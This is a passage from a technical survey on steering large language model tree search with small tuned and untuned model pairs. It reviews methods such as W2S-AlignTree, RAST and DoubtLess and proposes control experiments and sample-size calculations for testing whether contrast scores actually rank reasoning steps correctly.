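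| Expert | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

Search guided by Zephyr raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate by 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for best-of-N, which chose among four finished responses. The 1.3-point difference is smaller than the standard error of a win rate on 805 instructions, roughly 1.7 points. The full set of tests gives stronger support for scoring unfinished text, since search beat best-of-N in all ten combinations of pair and expert, including two with Llama-2-7B-chat.

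Two other comparisons suggest that the gains came from scoring chunks with the pair. Beam search using only the expert's probabilities scored 34.9% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 21.9%. Adding the pair's log-ratio to the expert's token probabilities gave Llama-2-70B-chat 15.5% with Zephyr and 16.6% with Tulu, compared with about 19% when the search used the log-ratio to choose between chunks.

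A guide's own win rate is a poor indicator of how useful it is. Tulu was the weaker of the two tuned models and scored only 0.4 points above its untuned version, yet using it as a guide gave the best result in the table.

The method uses little compute for a search. If compute is proportional to model size, scoring with two 7-billion-parameter models adds 20% to the compute a 70-billion-parameter expert uses to generate the candidates. With four candidates per round, the total is about 4.8 times the compute for a single response.

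The best settings depended on the task. With a budget of 16 candidates per round and a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, keeping one response and trying 16 continuations worked best for writing positive film reviews. For summaries, keeping eight responses and trying two continuations of each worked better. Shorter chunks were better for reviews, which a few words can make positive, while chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries, whose quality depends on longer passages. Reasoning is probably closer to summarization here, because the effect of a step may show only several steps later.

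None of these tasks has a correct answer that a program could check. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the method helps with reasoning and programming.

### The same score in Monte Carlo tree search

Weak-to-strong search can't return to a response after discarding it. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same log-ratio in MCTS, which can return to branches it passed over earlier. The large model generates several chunks from a node, and the pair of small models scores the text up to the end of each chunk. When the search runs out of iterations, it collects complete responses from the most promising parts of the tree and returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

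Unlike ordinary MCTS, their system gives each node the highest score found below it instead of an average. Suppose the chunks in one branch score 0.9, −0.5 and −0.7, and those in another all score 0.3. The averages are −0.1 and 0.3, so averaging ranks the second branch higher, while taking the maximum ranks the first higher. Using the maximum makes sense when the program will return only one response, since poor alternatives do no harm once it has found a good one. But a single overrated chunk can lead the search into a bad branch.

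The selection rule also takes the expert's uncertainty into account. For a child node $s$ with parent $s_p$, the program computes

$$R(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s_p)}}{1+N(s)}\,\bigl(1 + w\,H(s)\bigr)$$

$R(s)$ is the highest score found so far, $P(s)$ is the geometric mean of the expert's token probabilities in the chunk, and $N$ is the number of visits. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the expert's next-token distribution. The constants $c$ and $w$ control the size of the bonus. With $w = 0.5$, an entropy of 0.2 multiplies the bonus by 1.1 and an entropy of 2 doubles it, so the search tries more alternatives where the expert's predictions are less certain.

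Ding and colleagues report that their method gave Llama-3-8B a summarization score of 2.19, 15.9% above the 1.89 from weak-to-strong search. The expert alone scored 1.57. The percentage means little because the scores come from a reward model whose scale includes negative numbers. That reward model had a validation accuracy of only 72%, so small differences in score may not mean better summaries. The comparison also favours the new method, which used the best of several settings while weak-to-strong search used one fixed set.

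The table shows the effect of the backup rule on the same task.

| Method with Llama-3-8B | Summarization score |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | 1.57 |
| MCTS with ordinary UCT and average backup | 1.40 |
| W2S-AlignTree with the average of the children | 1.46 |
| W2S-AlignTree with a mix of average and maximum | 1.85 |
| W2S-AlignTree with the maximum | 2.18 |

With ordinary averaging, MCTS did worse than no search, even though it used the same small pair. A version that passed only the latest score up the tree and left out the entropy term reached 2.12, so averaging seems to have been the main problem for this expert. This is relevant to any search that scores a node by the log-ratio of all the text so far, because that score already measures how good the position is, and averaging it with the scores of poor continuations makes it less accurate.

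W2S-AlignTree's advantage over weak-to-strong search was less consistent on instruction-following. With a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models as guides, it scored higher with both judge reward models for six of eight experts, and lower for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a pair of 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 1.45 to 1.14 with one judge and from 1.12 to 1.04 with the other. Guidance from a small pair may therefore do little to improve an expert that is already well tuned.

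The paper justifies using the small pair by assuming that each small model's probability for a response is proportional to the matching large model's probability raised to some power $\alpha$, with the same $\alpha$ for the tuned and untuned models. The small pair's log-ratio would then rank responses exactly as the large pair's would. But this assumption means that each small model ranks all responses in the same order as its large counterpart. On a hard reasoning problem, a small model often gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one when a large model does not, so the assumption is least plausible on the problems where guidance would help most. The paper allows for some error, and mistakes that both small models share still cancel out in the log-ratio.

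Anyone reimplementing the final ranking should be careful with equation 10, which reads

$$\frac{\ln \pi(y \mid x)}{\ln \pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The printed formula is a ratio of logarithms, but the derivation requires the logarithm of a ratio. The two can rank responses in opposite orders. If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the tuned model and −50 under the untuned one, the log-ratio is +10 and the printed formula gives 0.8. For a second response with those values swapped, the log-ratio is −10 and the printed formula gives 1.25. A program that maximized the printed formula would choose the second response, which is less probable under the tuned model.

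The appendix and pseudocode subtract the logarithms, so the equation is almost certainly a misprint, although the conference version by Ding and colleagues repeats it. The description of the experiments also seems to swap the symbols for the tuned and untuned GPT-2 models. The released code should settle both points.

W2S-AlignTree was tested on sentiment, summaries and instruction-following, but not on reasoning. A first reasoning test would be easy to add to SC-MCTS*, because Gao and colleagues list Llama-3.2-1B, the untuned model in the Llama pair, as their amateur. Loading Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as well would complete the pair. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was tuned to follow instructions in general, so the pair's score may not be higher for better plans.

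### Small pairs on reasoning tasks

There is evidence that small pairs can help with reasoning, but it comes from methods that change the expert's token probabilities instead of scoring its steps. At each token, these methods add the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' logits to the expert's:

$$z(v) = z_e(v) + \lambda\,[z_{\text{tuned}}(v) - z_{\text{untuned}}(v)]$$

In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used pairs in which the tuned model had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy with Qwen-2.5-32B as the expert and $\lambda = 1$.

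| Guidance | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 3.3% | 93.1% |
| 1.5B pair | 73.7% | 12.5% | 93.3% |
| 7B pair | 79.0% | 16.4% | 94.4% |
| 14B pair | 80.7% | 18.3% | 95.3% |
| Expert trained directly | 81.3% | 27.6% | 95.7% |

On MATH500, the 14-billion-parameter pair gave almost all the benefit of training the expert directly, but only 62% of it on the harder AIME problems. The first row comes from greedy decoding and the others from 32 sampled runs per problem, so the gains are approximate. The smallest pair was also at a disadvantage because its tuned model was trained with a different prompt from the one used in the test.

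A guide seems to work better when it is fairly close to the expert in ability. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter pair gave a 14-billion-parameter expert 94% of the gain from direct training, but gave a 32-billion-parameter expert 82%. An amateur, by contrast, usually works better when it is much weaker than the expert, because it only has to make informative errors rather than identify promising steps, as the pair must.

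Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) found in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* that a much smaller pair can still help. Their tuned guide was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Across six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 35.0% alone and 42.5% with guidance, a relative gain of 21.5%. The guide averaged 33.1% on its own. It beat the large model on some competition mathematics. On science questions it scored only 28.9% against the large model's 36.9%, but its guidance still raised the large model to 41.8%. Training the large model itself on the same kind of reasoning would have helped much more, since a 32-billion-parameter model with that training averaged 60.2%.

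Gains were smaller when the expert had already learned to reason at length. Guiding such an expert with a pair made from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning raised its score from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025, which is less than one more problem solved per contest.

These results are a weak guide to how the same pairs would score steps in a search. Ouyang and colleagues had an untuned 32-billion-parameter model predict each token of solutions written by its tuned version, and it chose the same token more than 95% of the time. The two models differed mainly at words that start a check, try another approach or go back to correct an error. If the small pairs differ in the same way, a step such as "Wait, let me check that" could get a high log-ratio whatever the quality of the reasoning around it. Changing token probabilities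 makes the expert check more often, which can improve its answer. But a search needs scores that rank the right step above the others, and a pair that prompts useful checks may not provide them.

### One small model with two instructions

A program can also create a pair from a single small model by giving it two different instructions. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) does this to stop a reasoning model from repeatedly checking the same answer. The program runs Qwen3-0.6B twice on everything Qwen3-32B has written so far, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check every step. It multiplies the difference between the two sets of logits by 5 and adds the result to the large model's logits. It considers only tokens to which the large model already gives a high probability, and it leaves the large model's score for ending its reasoning unchanged.

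On 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, this reduced the number of thinking tokens by 31%. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen regard as unchanged. On the benchmarks where they could locate the first correct answer, most of the reduction came after it. When they assigned the same adjustments to random tokens as a control, the length changed by only 1%, so the effect depended on which tokens the small model chose, not just on disturbing the logits.

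The small model can easily have too much influence. On the 2025 AIME, doubling the multiplier from 5 to 10 lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. With the multiplier kept at 5, replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one of 1.7 or 4 billion parameters cut thinking tokens by close to 60% and also reduced accuracy.

The method works with such a small model because the model's task is easy. As Luo and Chen point out, a model can often recognize that a sentence is starting another check even if it couldn't solve the problem. Choosing between two moves in a plan requires more understanding, so in a tree search, a pair like this might be more useful for avoiding branches that only repeat earlier work than for deciding which new step is correct.

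### When weak guidance fails

The results from RAST suggest that a wide gap in ability can weaken guidance. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern in training for image recognition, where the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor's accuracy dropped further below what the large model could reach.

Unfamiliar material can do more damage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used it to label corrupted ones for a larger model. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the larger model ended up less accurate than the small one. They got better results by combining several small models and learning during training how much weight to give each. A search could also combine several pairs of small models, but it would need solved problems to find the right weights.

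Good results on familiar data can hide the problem. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion. They tested each one on new examples from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. In one case, the larger model had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but was 0.39 points less accurate than its weak teacher on another. A PGR that high means the formula divided by a number close to zero, because training on correct labels would have given almost no advantage over the weak teacher. It is safer to report the accuracies alongside the PGR.

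Their remedy limits how far the large model's internal representations move during training. It gave the best or tied-for-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one model trained this way did 2.61 points worse than its weak teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. The remedy has no direct equivalent in a search, because the search leaves the expert unchanged. The need to test a small pair on the intended task does carry over, since a pair tuned on grade-school mathematics could rank arithmetic steps well but rank Blocksworld moves badly.

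In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) offer a way to identify unreliable guidance from scores on individual steps. They train a process reward model for biology questions, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. Expert labels for each step would be too expensive, so they collect weak labels from two sources. Language models judge whether the step is correct, and rollouts from the step measure how often it leads to the known answer. A majority vote decides each step's label.

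Chan and colleagues warn that a model trained on all these labels may learn the labellers' errors. They therefore measure reliability by how far the labellers agree on the step itself and how far they agree, on average, on the 20 most similar steps in the collection. A step can do well on only one measure. For example, all the labellers may approve a step of a kind that usually divides them, which makes their agreement less convincing. The method sorts steps into four groups by these two measures, balances the groups when choosing training examples, and can leave out labels from any group during training. The resulting reward models were competitive with fewer labelled steps.

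A tree search could use a simpler version of the first measure. Two or three pairs of small models could score every candidate step, and the program could sample completions only where the pairs rank the candidates differently. This would miss any mistake that all the pairs share.

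## How the score misleads the search, and how to test for it

Mistakes that both models share are only one way a contrast score can mislead a search. A step can also score well because of its wording or length, or because the search has tried so many steps that it has found one that scores higher than it should. Nobody seems to have studied these failures in a search guided by a contrast score, so the evidence comes from trained models that score steps and from contrastive decoding in models that describe images.

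### Wording scored as insight

A log-ratio can rank "stack red atop blue" above "stack red on blue" just because the expert uses "atop" more often than the amateur does.

The symptom is a score that changes when only a step's wording changes. To measure this, a tester can have the expert reword each of 100 steps several times, then compare how much the scores vary among versions of the same step with how much they vary among sibling steps. If they vary about equally, the ranking of siblings depends largely on wording.

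In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a step a trained reward model relies on. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write each step in two parts, a plan in ordinary language and a calculation that carries it out. They then trained reward models that read different parts of the text, and used each one to choose among five candidates at every step. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting solutions for reward models trained from DeepSeekMath-7B.

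| What the reward model reads | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All plans and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations, no plans | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Latest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Everything so far and the next plan, but not its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the plans made no significant difference, and judging a plan before its calculation gave almost no gain. The second result is less general than the first, because judging the next plan raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.3 points with reward models that started from Qwen2-7B, though it still did almost nothing on MATH.

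A trained model can learn to ignore uninformative words, but a log-ratio counts every token. If most of the useful information is in the calculations, the surrounding prose mainly adds noise. One test is to sum the log-ratios only over the equations, or in Blocksworld only over the action and block names, and check whether this ranks siblings better.

### Longer steps favoured

Trained reward models can also have a length bias. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened solution steps by repeating text or by having a language model reword them more verbosely, without changing their meaning or correctness. Process reward models consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

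The correction estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. When the corrected model chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. A fixed penalty per token made them only 11% shorter and left accuracy at 44.8%. The bias therefore seems to involve verbose style as well as the number of tokens.

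The same padding test works for a contrast score, but the expert should generate the longer versions, because padding in another style could raise or lower the score. In a search, a sign of length bias is that the chosen steps get longer as the weight on the contrast increases, with no gain in accuracy. It also helps to record the number of steps, because Ma and colleagues found that their reward models tended to give higher scores to solutions with fewer steps.

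### Errors by the expert

The contrast makes matters worse when the amateur is right and the expert is wrong. Suppose "pick up red" is correct, and the models give these probabilities:

| Step | Expert | Amateur | Expert's log-probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.20 | −0.85 |
| Pick up orange | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.51 | +1.10 |

The wrong step scores 0.69 higher than the correct one on the expert's own log-probability, and 1.95 higher on the log-ratio. The larger gap means the search needs many more visits before the bonus for rarely visited branches can overcome it.

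When this failure occurs, the search gets problems wrong that the amateur solves alone or the expert solves in a single chain. A tester should count these losses as well as the gains. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) recommends the same for image models, because a method that corrects many wrong answers may also spoil many right ones.

Errors that both models share are harder to detect. If both models assign a probability of 0.6 to the wrong step and 0.3 to the right one, both log-ratios are zero, and the choice depends on the other rewards and the visit counts. In that case, sibling scores are likely to be close together where solutions first go wrong, and the same problems are likely to fail whatever weight the contrast has. Reversing the contrast's sign can't help either. The search needs information from another source, such as a checker or a third model that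 makes different mistakes.

### Scores that rise while accuracy stalls

Over-optimization means that more search keeps raising the score but no longer improves the solutions. It can happen even when the score is accurate for nearly every step. Suppose 30% of candidate steps are good and score 1, 69% are bad and score 0, and 1% are bad but score 5. The search takes the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates, so it chooses a good step if there is at least one good candidate and no overrated one, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.69^N$.

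| Candidates | Average top score | Chance that the chosen step is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 73% |
| 8 | 1.26 | 87% |
| 16 | 1.59 | 85% |
| 64 | 2.90 | 53% |

As the number of candidates grows from 8 to 64, the chosen step's score more than doubles, but the step itself gets much worse. Capping scores at 2 would lower the overrated steps' scores, but those steps would still rank first.

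Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with trained scoring models. They compared beam search, which keeps the best partial solutions at each step, with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of sampling with one solution per problem. By 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points lower. On MATH, search guided by a model trained to predict final success fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points lower at 32.

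The losses were largest on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. On the top difficulty level of MATH, the lead of 7.0 points with one solution became a deficit of 23.9 points with 32 solutions. Of the searches that failed under the success-predicting model, 77 to 89% had at some stage discarded every partial solution that could still have reached the right answer. Choosing almost at random would have kept a workable partial solution more often, by 6.1 points on MATH.

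These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is right, so they don't reflect how hard it is to choose the final answer. MCTS should be less vulnerable than beam search because it can return to branches it passed over, but its performance can still decline with more compute.

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues tested a search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A fine-tuned Llama2-7B proposed steps, and a trained value network estimated how likely each partial solution was to succeed. They also tested ReSCALE, which uses the same two models but selects steps by a different rule. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K at different token budgets.

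| Search | 500 to 2,000 tokens | 6,000 to 8,000 | 16,000 to 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |

The AlphaZero-style search concentrated its visits on a few steps and then chose by visit count, so an early preference was hard to reverse. ReSCALE uses sequential halving at the root. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four candidates two simulations each, drops the worse half again, and gives the last two candidates four each. In a separate test, removing sequential halving lowered performance by 4.7 points, and removing the random noise that helps choose the initial candidates lowered it by 1.7.

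Since both searches used the same value network, a drop in accuracy at larger budgets does not prove that the score caused it. A tester who sees such a drop can rerun the search with sequential halving. If accuracy recovers, the selection rule was probably the main problem. If accuracy still falls while the average score of the returned solutions rises, the score is the more likely cause. Gao and colleagues stopped at ten iterations, too few to show whether the accuracy of SC-MCTS* would eventually fall.

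Scores for early steps need particular attention. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that a process reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Choosing the best of 20 candidates at each step, instead of the best of six, did not improve accuracy (71.2% versus 71.6%).

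### Gains that do not come from the contrast

A contrastive method can improve results for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Yin and colleagues found this in methods meant to stop image models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. The amateur in these methods is the same model with a damaged input, such as a noisy image or a misleading instruction. The main test asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image, and the right answer is "Yes" half the time.

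With greedy decoding, contrast with a noisy image made LLaVA-v1.5-7B answer "Yes" more often. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set of questions where the model had said "Yes" only 39.2% of the time, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another set where it had already said "Yes" 54.0% of the time. A rule that changed close decisions to "Yes", with no contrast, reached 89.6% on the first set. The contrast helped where a general shift towards "Yes" happened to suit the questions.

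When the models sampled their answers, the plausibility constraint explained much of the gain. In one example, the model gave the right answer, "No", a probability of 91.2%, so ordinary sampling would wrongly answer "Yes" the other 8.8% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the cutoff is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly.

Yin and colleagues therefore kept the constraint and removed the contrast. Over nine combinations of model and question set, the constraint alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. The three full methods, which use both the constraint and the contrast, raised it by 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains. That is too strong for the best method, where the constraint accounts for about 70% of the gain, while the other two methods gained less than the constraint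 did alone.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same control on longer text. The table gives the share of 500 image captions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
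| Constraint and contrast with a noisy image | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Constraint and contrast with part of the image data removed | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best with all three models, and the constraint alone beat both contrastive methods with two of them. With 500 captions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small differences are weak evidence. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. For LLaVA, the noise gave 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for the noisy-image contrast it replaced.

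They traced the problem partly to information that both sides of the subtraction share. The amateur models could still largely tell whether an object was present, so the subtraction mostly removed that information. The "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues describe has a similar cause.

Contrasting an image model with itself is very different from contrasting a 70-billion-parameter expert with a 1-billion-parameter amateur, so the results don't show that contrast fails for reasoning steps. But the same controls are easy to apply to tree search. In one, the search discards implausible steps as usual and ranks the rest without the amateur. Another tests for a general shift like the one towards "Yes" by replacing each step's contrast score with the average for its type of action. If the search does just as well with these averages, the contrast was only favouring some types of action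 over others, such as "stack" over "put down", regardless of the position of the blocks.

### Testing the ranking first

The test that takes the least compute doesn't involve search. The tester takes pairs of sibling steps, one good and one bad, and counts how often the contrast score ranks the good one first, as when choosing an amateur. People should label the steps, because another model may make the same errors as the expert. PRM800K, a public set of human-labelled mathematics steps, includes positions where people rated several alternative steps.

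If the score ranks 60% of pairs correctly, about 200 pairs from different problems give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference from guessing. At 55%, about 800 pairs are needed. A score that does no better than guessing on this test is unlikely to justify a full search. It is then worth repeating the test on the expert's own steps, because another model wrote the steps in PRM800K and the contrast may partly reflect their unfamiliar style.

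Gao and colleagues report that their combined reward correlates with progress towards the goal in Blocksworld. This is encouraging, but it can't replace the sibling test because the analysis pools steps from different positions. A reward could correlate with progress overall without correctly ranking the choices at any one position. The analysis also doesn't separate the JSD from the other rewards.

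### Control runs

If the score passes, the next stage is to run the same search with six different rewards. Every run should use the same problems, candidate steps per position, number of iterations and plausibility constraint.

| Run | Reward for each step |
|---|---|
| Random | A random number with the same mean and spread as the contrast score |
| Expert alone | The expert's log-probability |
| Contrast alone | The contrast score |
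| Both | The expert's log-probability plus the weighted contrast score |
| Sign reversed | The expert's log-probability minus the weighted contrast score |
| Wrong problem | As in "both", but the amateur reads a different problem |

The main comparison, which the SC-MCTS* ablation leaves out, is between "both" and "expert alone". Since all the runs keep the constraint, "expert alone" is also the control that Yin and colleagues used. The random run shows how much the search gains just from trying several steps. It needs at least three seeds because a single seed may give a lucky result.

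Reversing the sign does more than spoil the score. With a log-ratio and a weight of $\lambda$, the reward becomes

$$\log p_e - \lambda(\log p_e - \log p_a) = (1-\lambda)\log p_e + \lambda \log p_a$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, this is the average of the two models' log-probabilities, so the search favours steps to which both models assign high probability. If this run beats "both", adding the amateur's log-probability is more useful than subtracting it. If the two runs do equally well and each beats "expert alone", the gain may come from the search trying a wider variety of steps.

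In the wrong-problem run, the amateur's probabilities still reflect its usual style and its preference for common phrases, but not whether the step suits the actual problem. In Blocksworld, it is best to change only the goal, so that the same moves remain legal. For the three-block puzzle, the amateur might be given the goal of putting blue on orange. If this run does as well as "both", giving the amateur the correct problem adds nothing. The contrast could still help by discounting text that is likely in any context, similar to the MITS score, which compares one model's probabilities with and without the question.

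The tester should set $C$ and $\lambda$ on problems outside the test set and put the same effort into tuning every run. Gao and colleagues used about 800 GPU hours on tuning and development before their main tests, and a baseline with default settings would be at a disadvantage against a method that had received that much work.

### Comparing with simpler methods

A contrast score that beats its controls may still be a poor use of compute. The last stage therefore compares it, at equal GPU time, with a majority vote over independent solutions and with a trained process reward model. The reward model should be run twice, once to guide the same tree search and once to choose among complete solutions.

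Cinquin and colleagues show why both runs matter. They averaged results over 23 sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writing the solutions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Reward model chooses among 8 solutions | 72.7% |
| Best beam search with the reward model | 71.9% |
| MCTS with the reward model | 71.2% |
| At least one of 8 solutions is right | 79.8% |

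The tree searches generated considerably more text than the eight solutions but were no more accurate. The expert often found a right answer that the reward model didn't choose (last row). Search can still do better in other settings. In tests by Ugadiarov and colleagues, even the smallest AlphaZero-style search scored 56.0%, compared with 53.4% for choosing among 32 complete solutions with the same value network.

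The compute total should include the amateur, the scoring passes and any discarded branches. The tester should separately report the extra compute and labels used to train the reward model, because avoiding them is the main attraction of a contrast score. This stage is easier in mathematics than in Blocksworld because trained reward models already exist for mathematics and solutions can agree on a final number, while two correct Blocksworld plans may list different moves. If any method uses a checker to choose its answer, all of them should.

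### How many problems the test needs

Suppose the aim is to detect a rise from 55.9% to 62.5%, the size of the first gain in the SC-MCTS* ablation. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the formula uses the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If each method gets its own set of problems, the number for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2465+0.2344)}{0.066^2} \approx 870$$

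Running both methods on the same problems takes far fewer, because problems that both solve or both fail don't affect the comparison. If exactly one method succeeds on a fraction $d$ of the problems, the number is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.20}{0.066^2} \approx 360$$

With 360 problems and $d = 0.20$, the methods would differ on 72. The better method would win about 48 of these, and the other would win about 24. The difference of 24 is 2.8 times its standard error, which is $\sqrt{72} \approx 8.5$. The required number of problems is proportional to $d$, so it is about 180 for $d = 0.10$ and 720 for $d = 0.40$. A pilot run can estimate $d$.

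With the ablation's 152 puzzles, an unpaired comparison has about a 22% chance of detecting a gain of this size, and a paired comparison with $d = 0.20$ has less than a 50% chance.

The 600 standard Blocksworld puzzles are enough for the paired test but not for two separate groups of 870. For five comparisons, each at a stricter 1% significance level, the paired test needs more puzzles, about 540. The contrast's gain over "expert alone" may also be smaller than 6.6 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 1,740 puzzles, but a program can generate as many new ones as needed.

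With a 70-billion-parameter expert, SC-MCTS* took about 16 minutes of GPU time per puzzle, so six runs on 360 puzzles would take about 570 GPU hours. An 8-billion-parameter expert would need roughly 65 GPU hours, so it is a sensible place to start.
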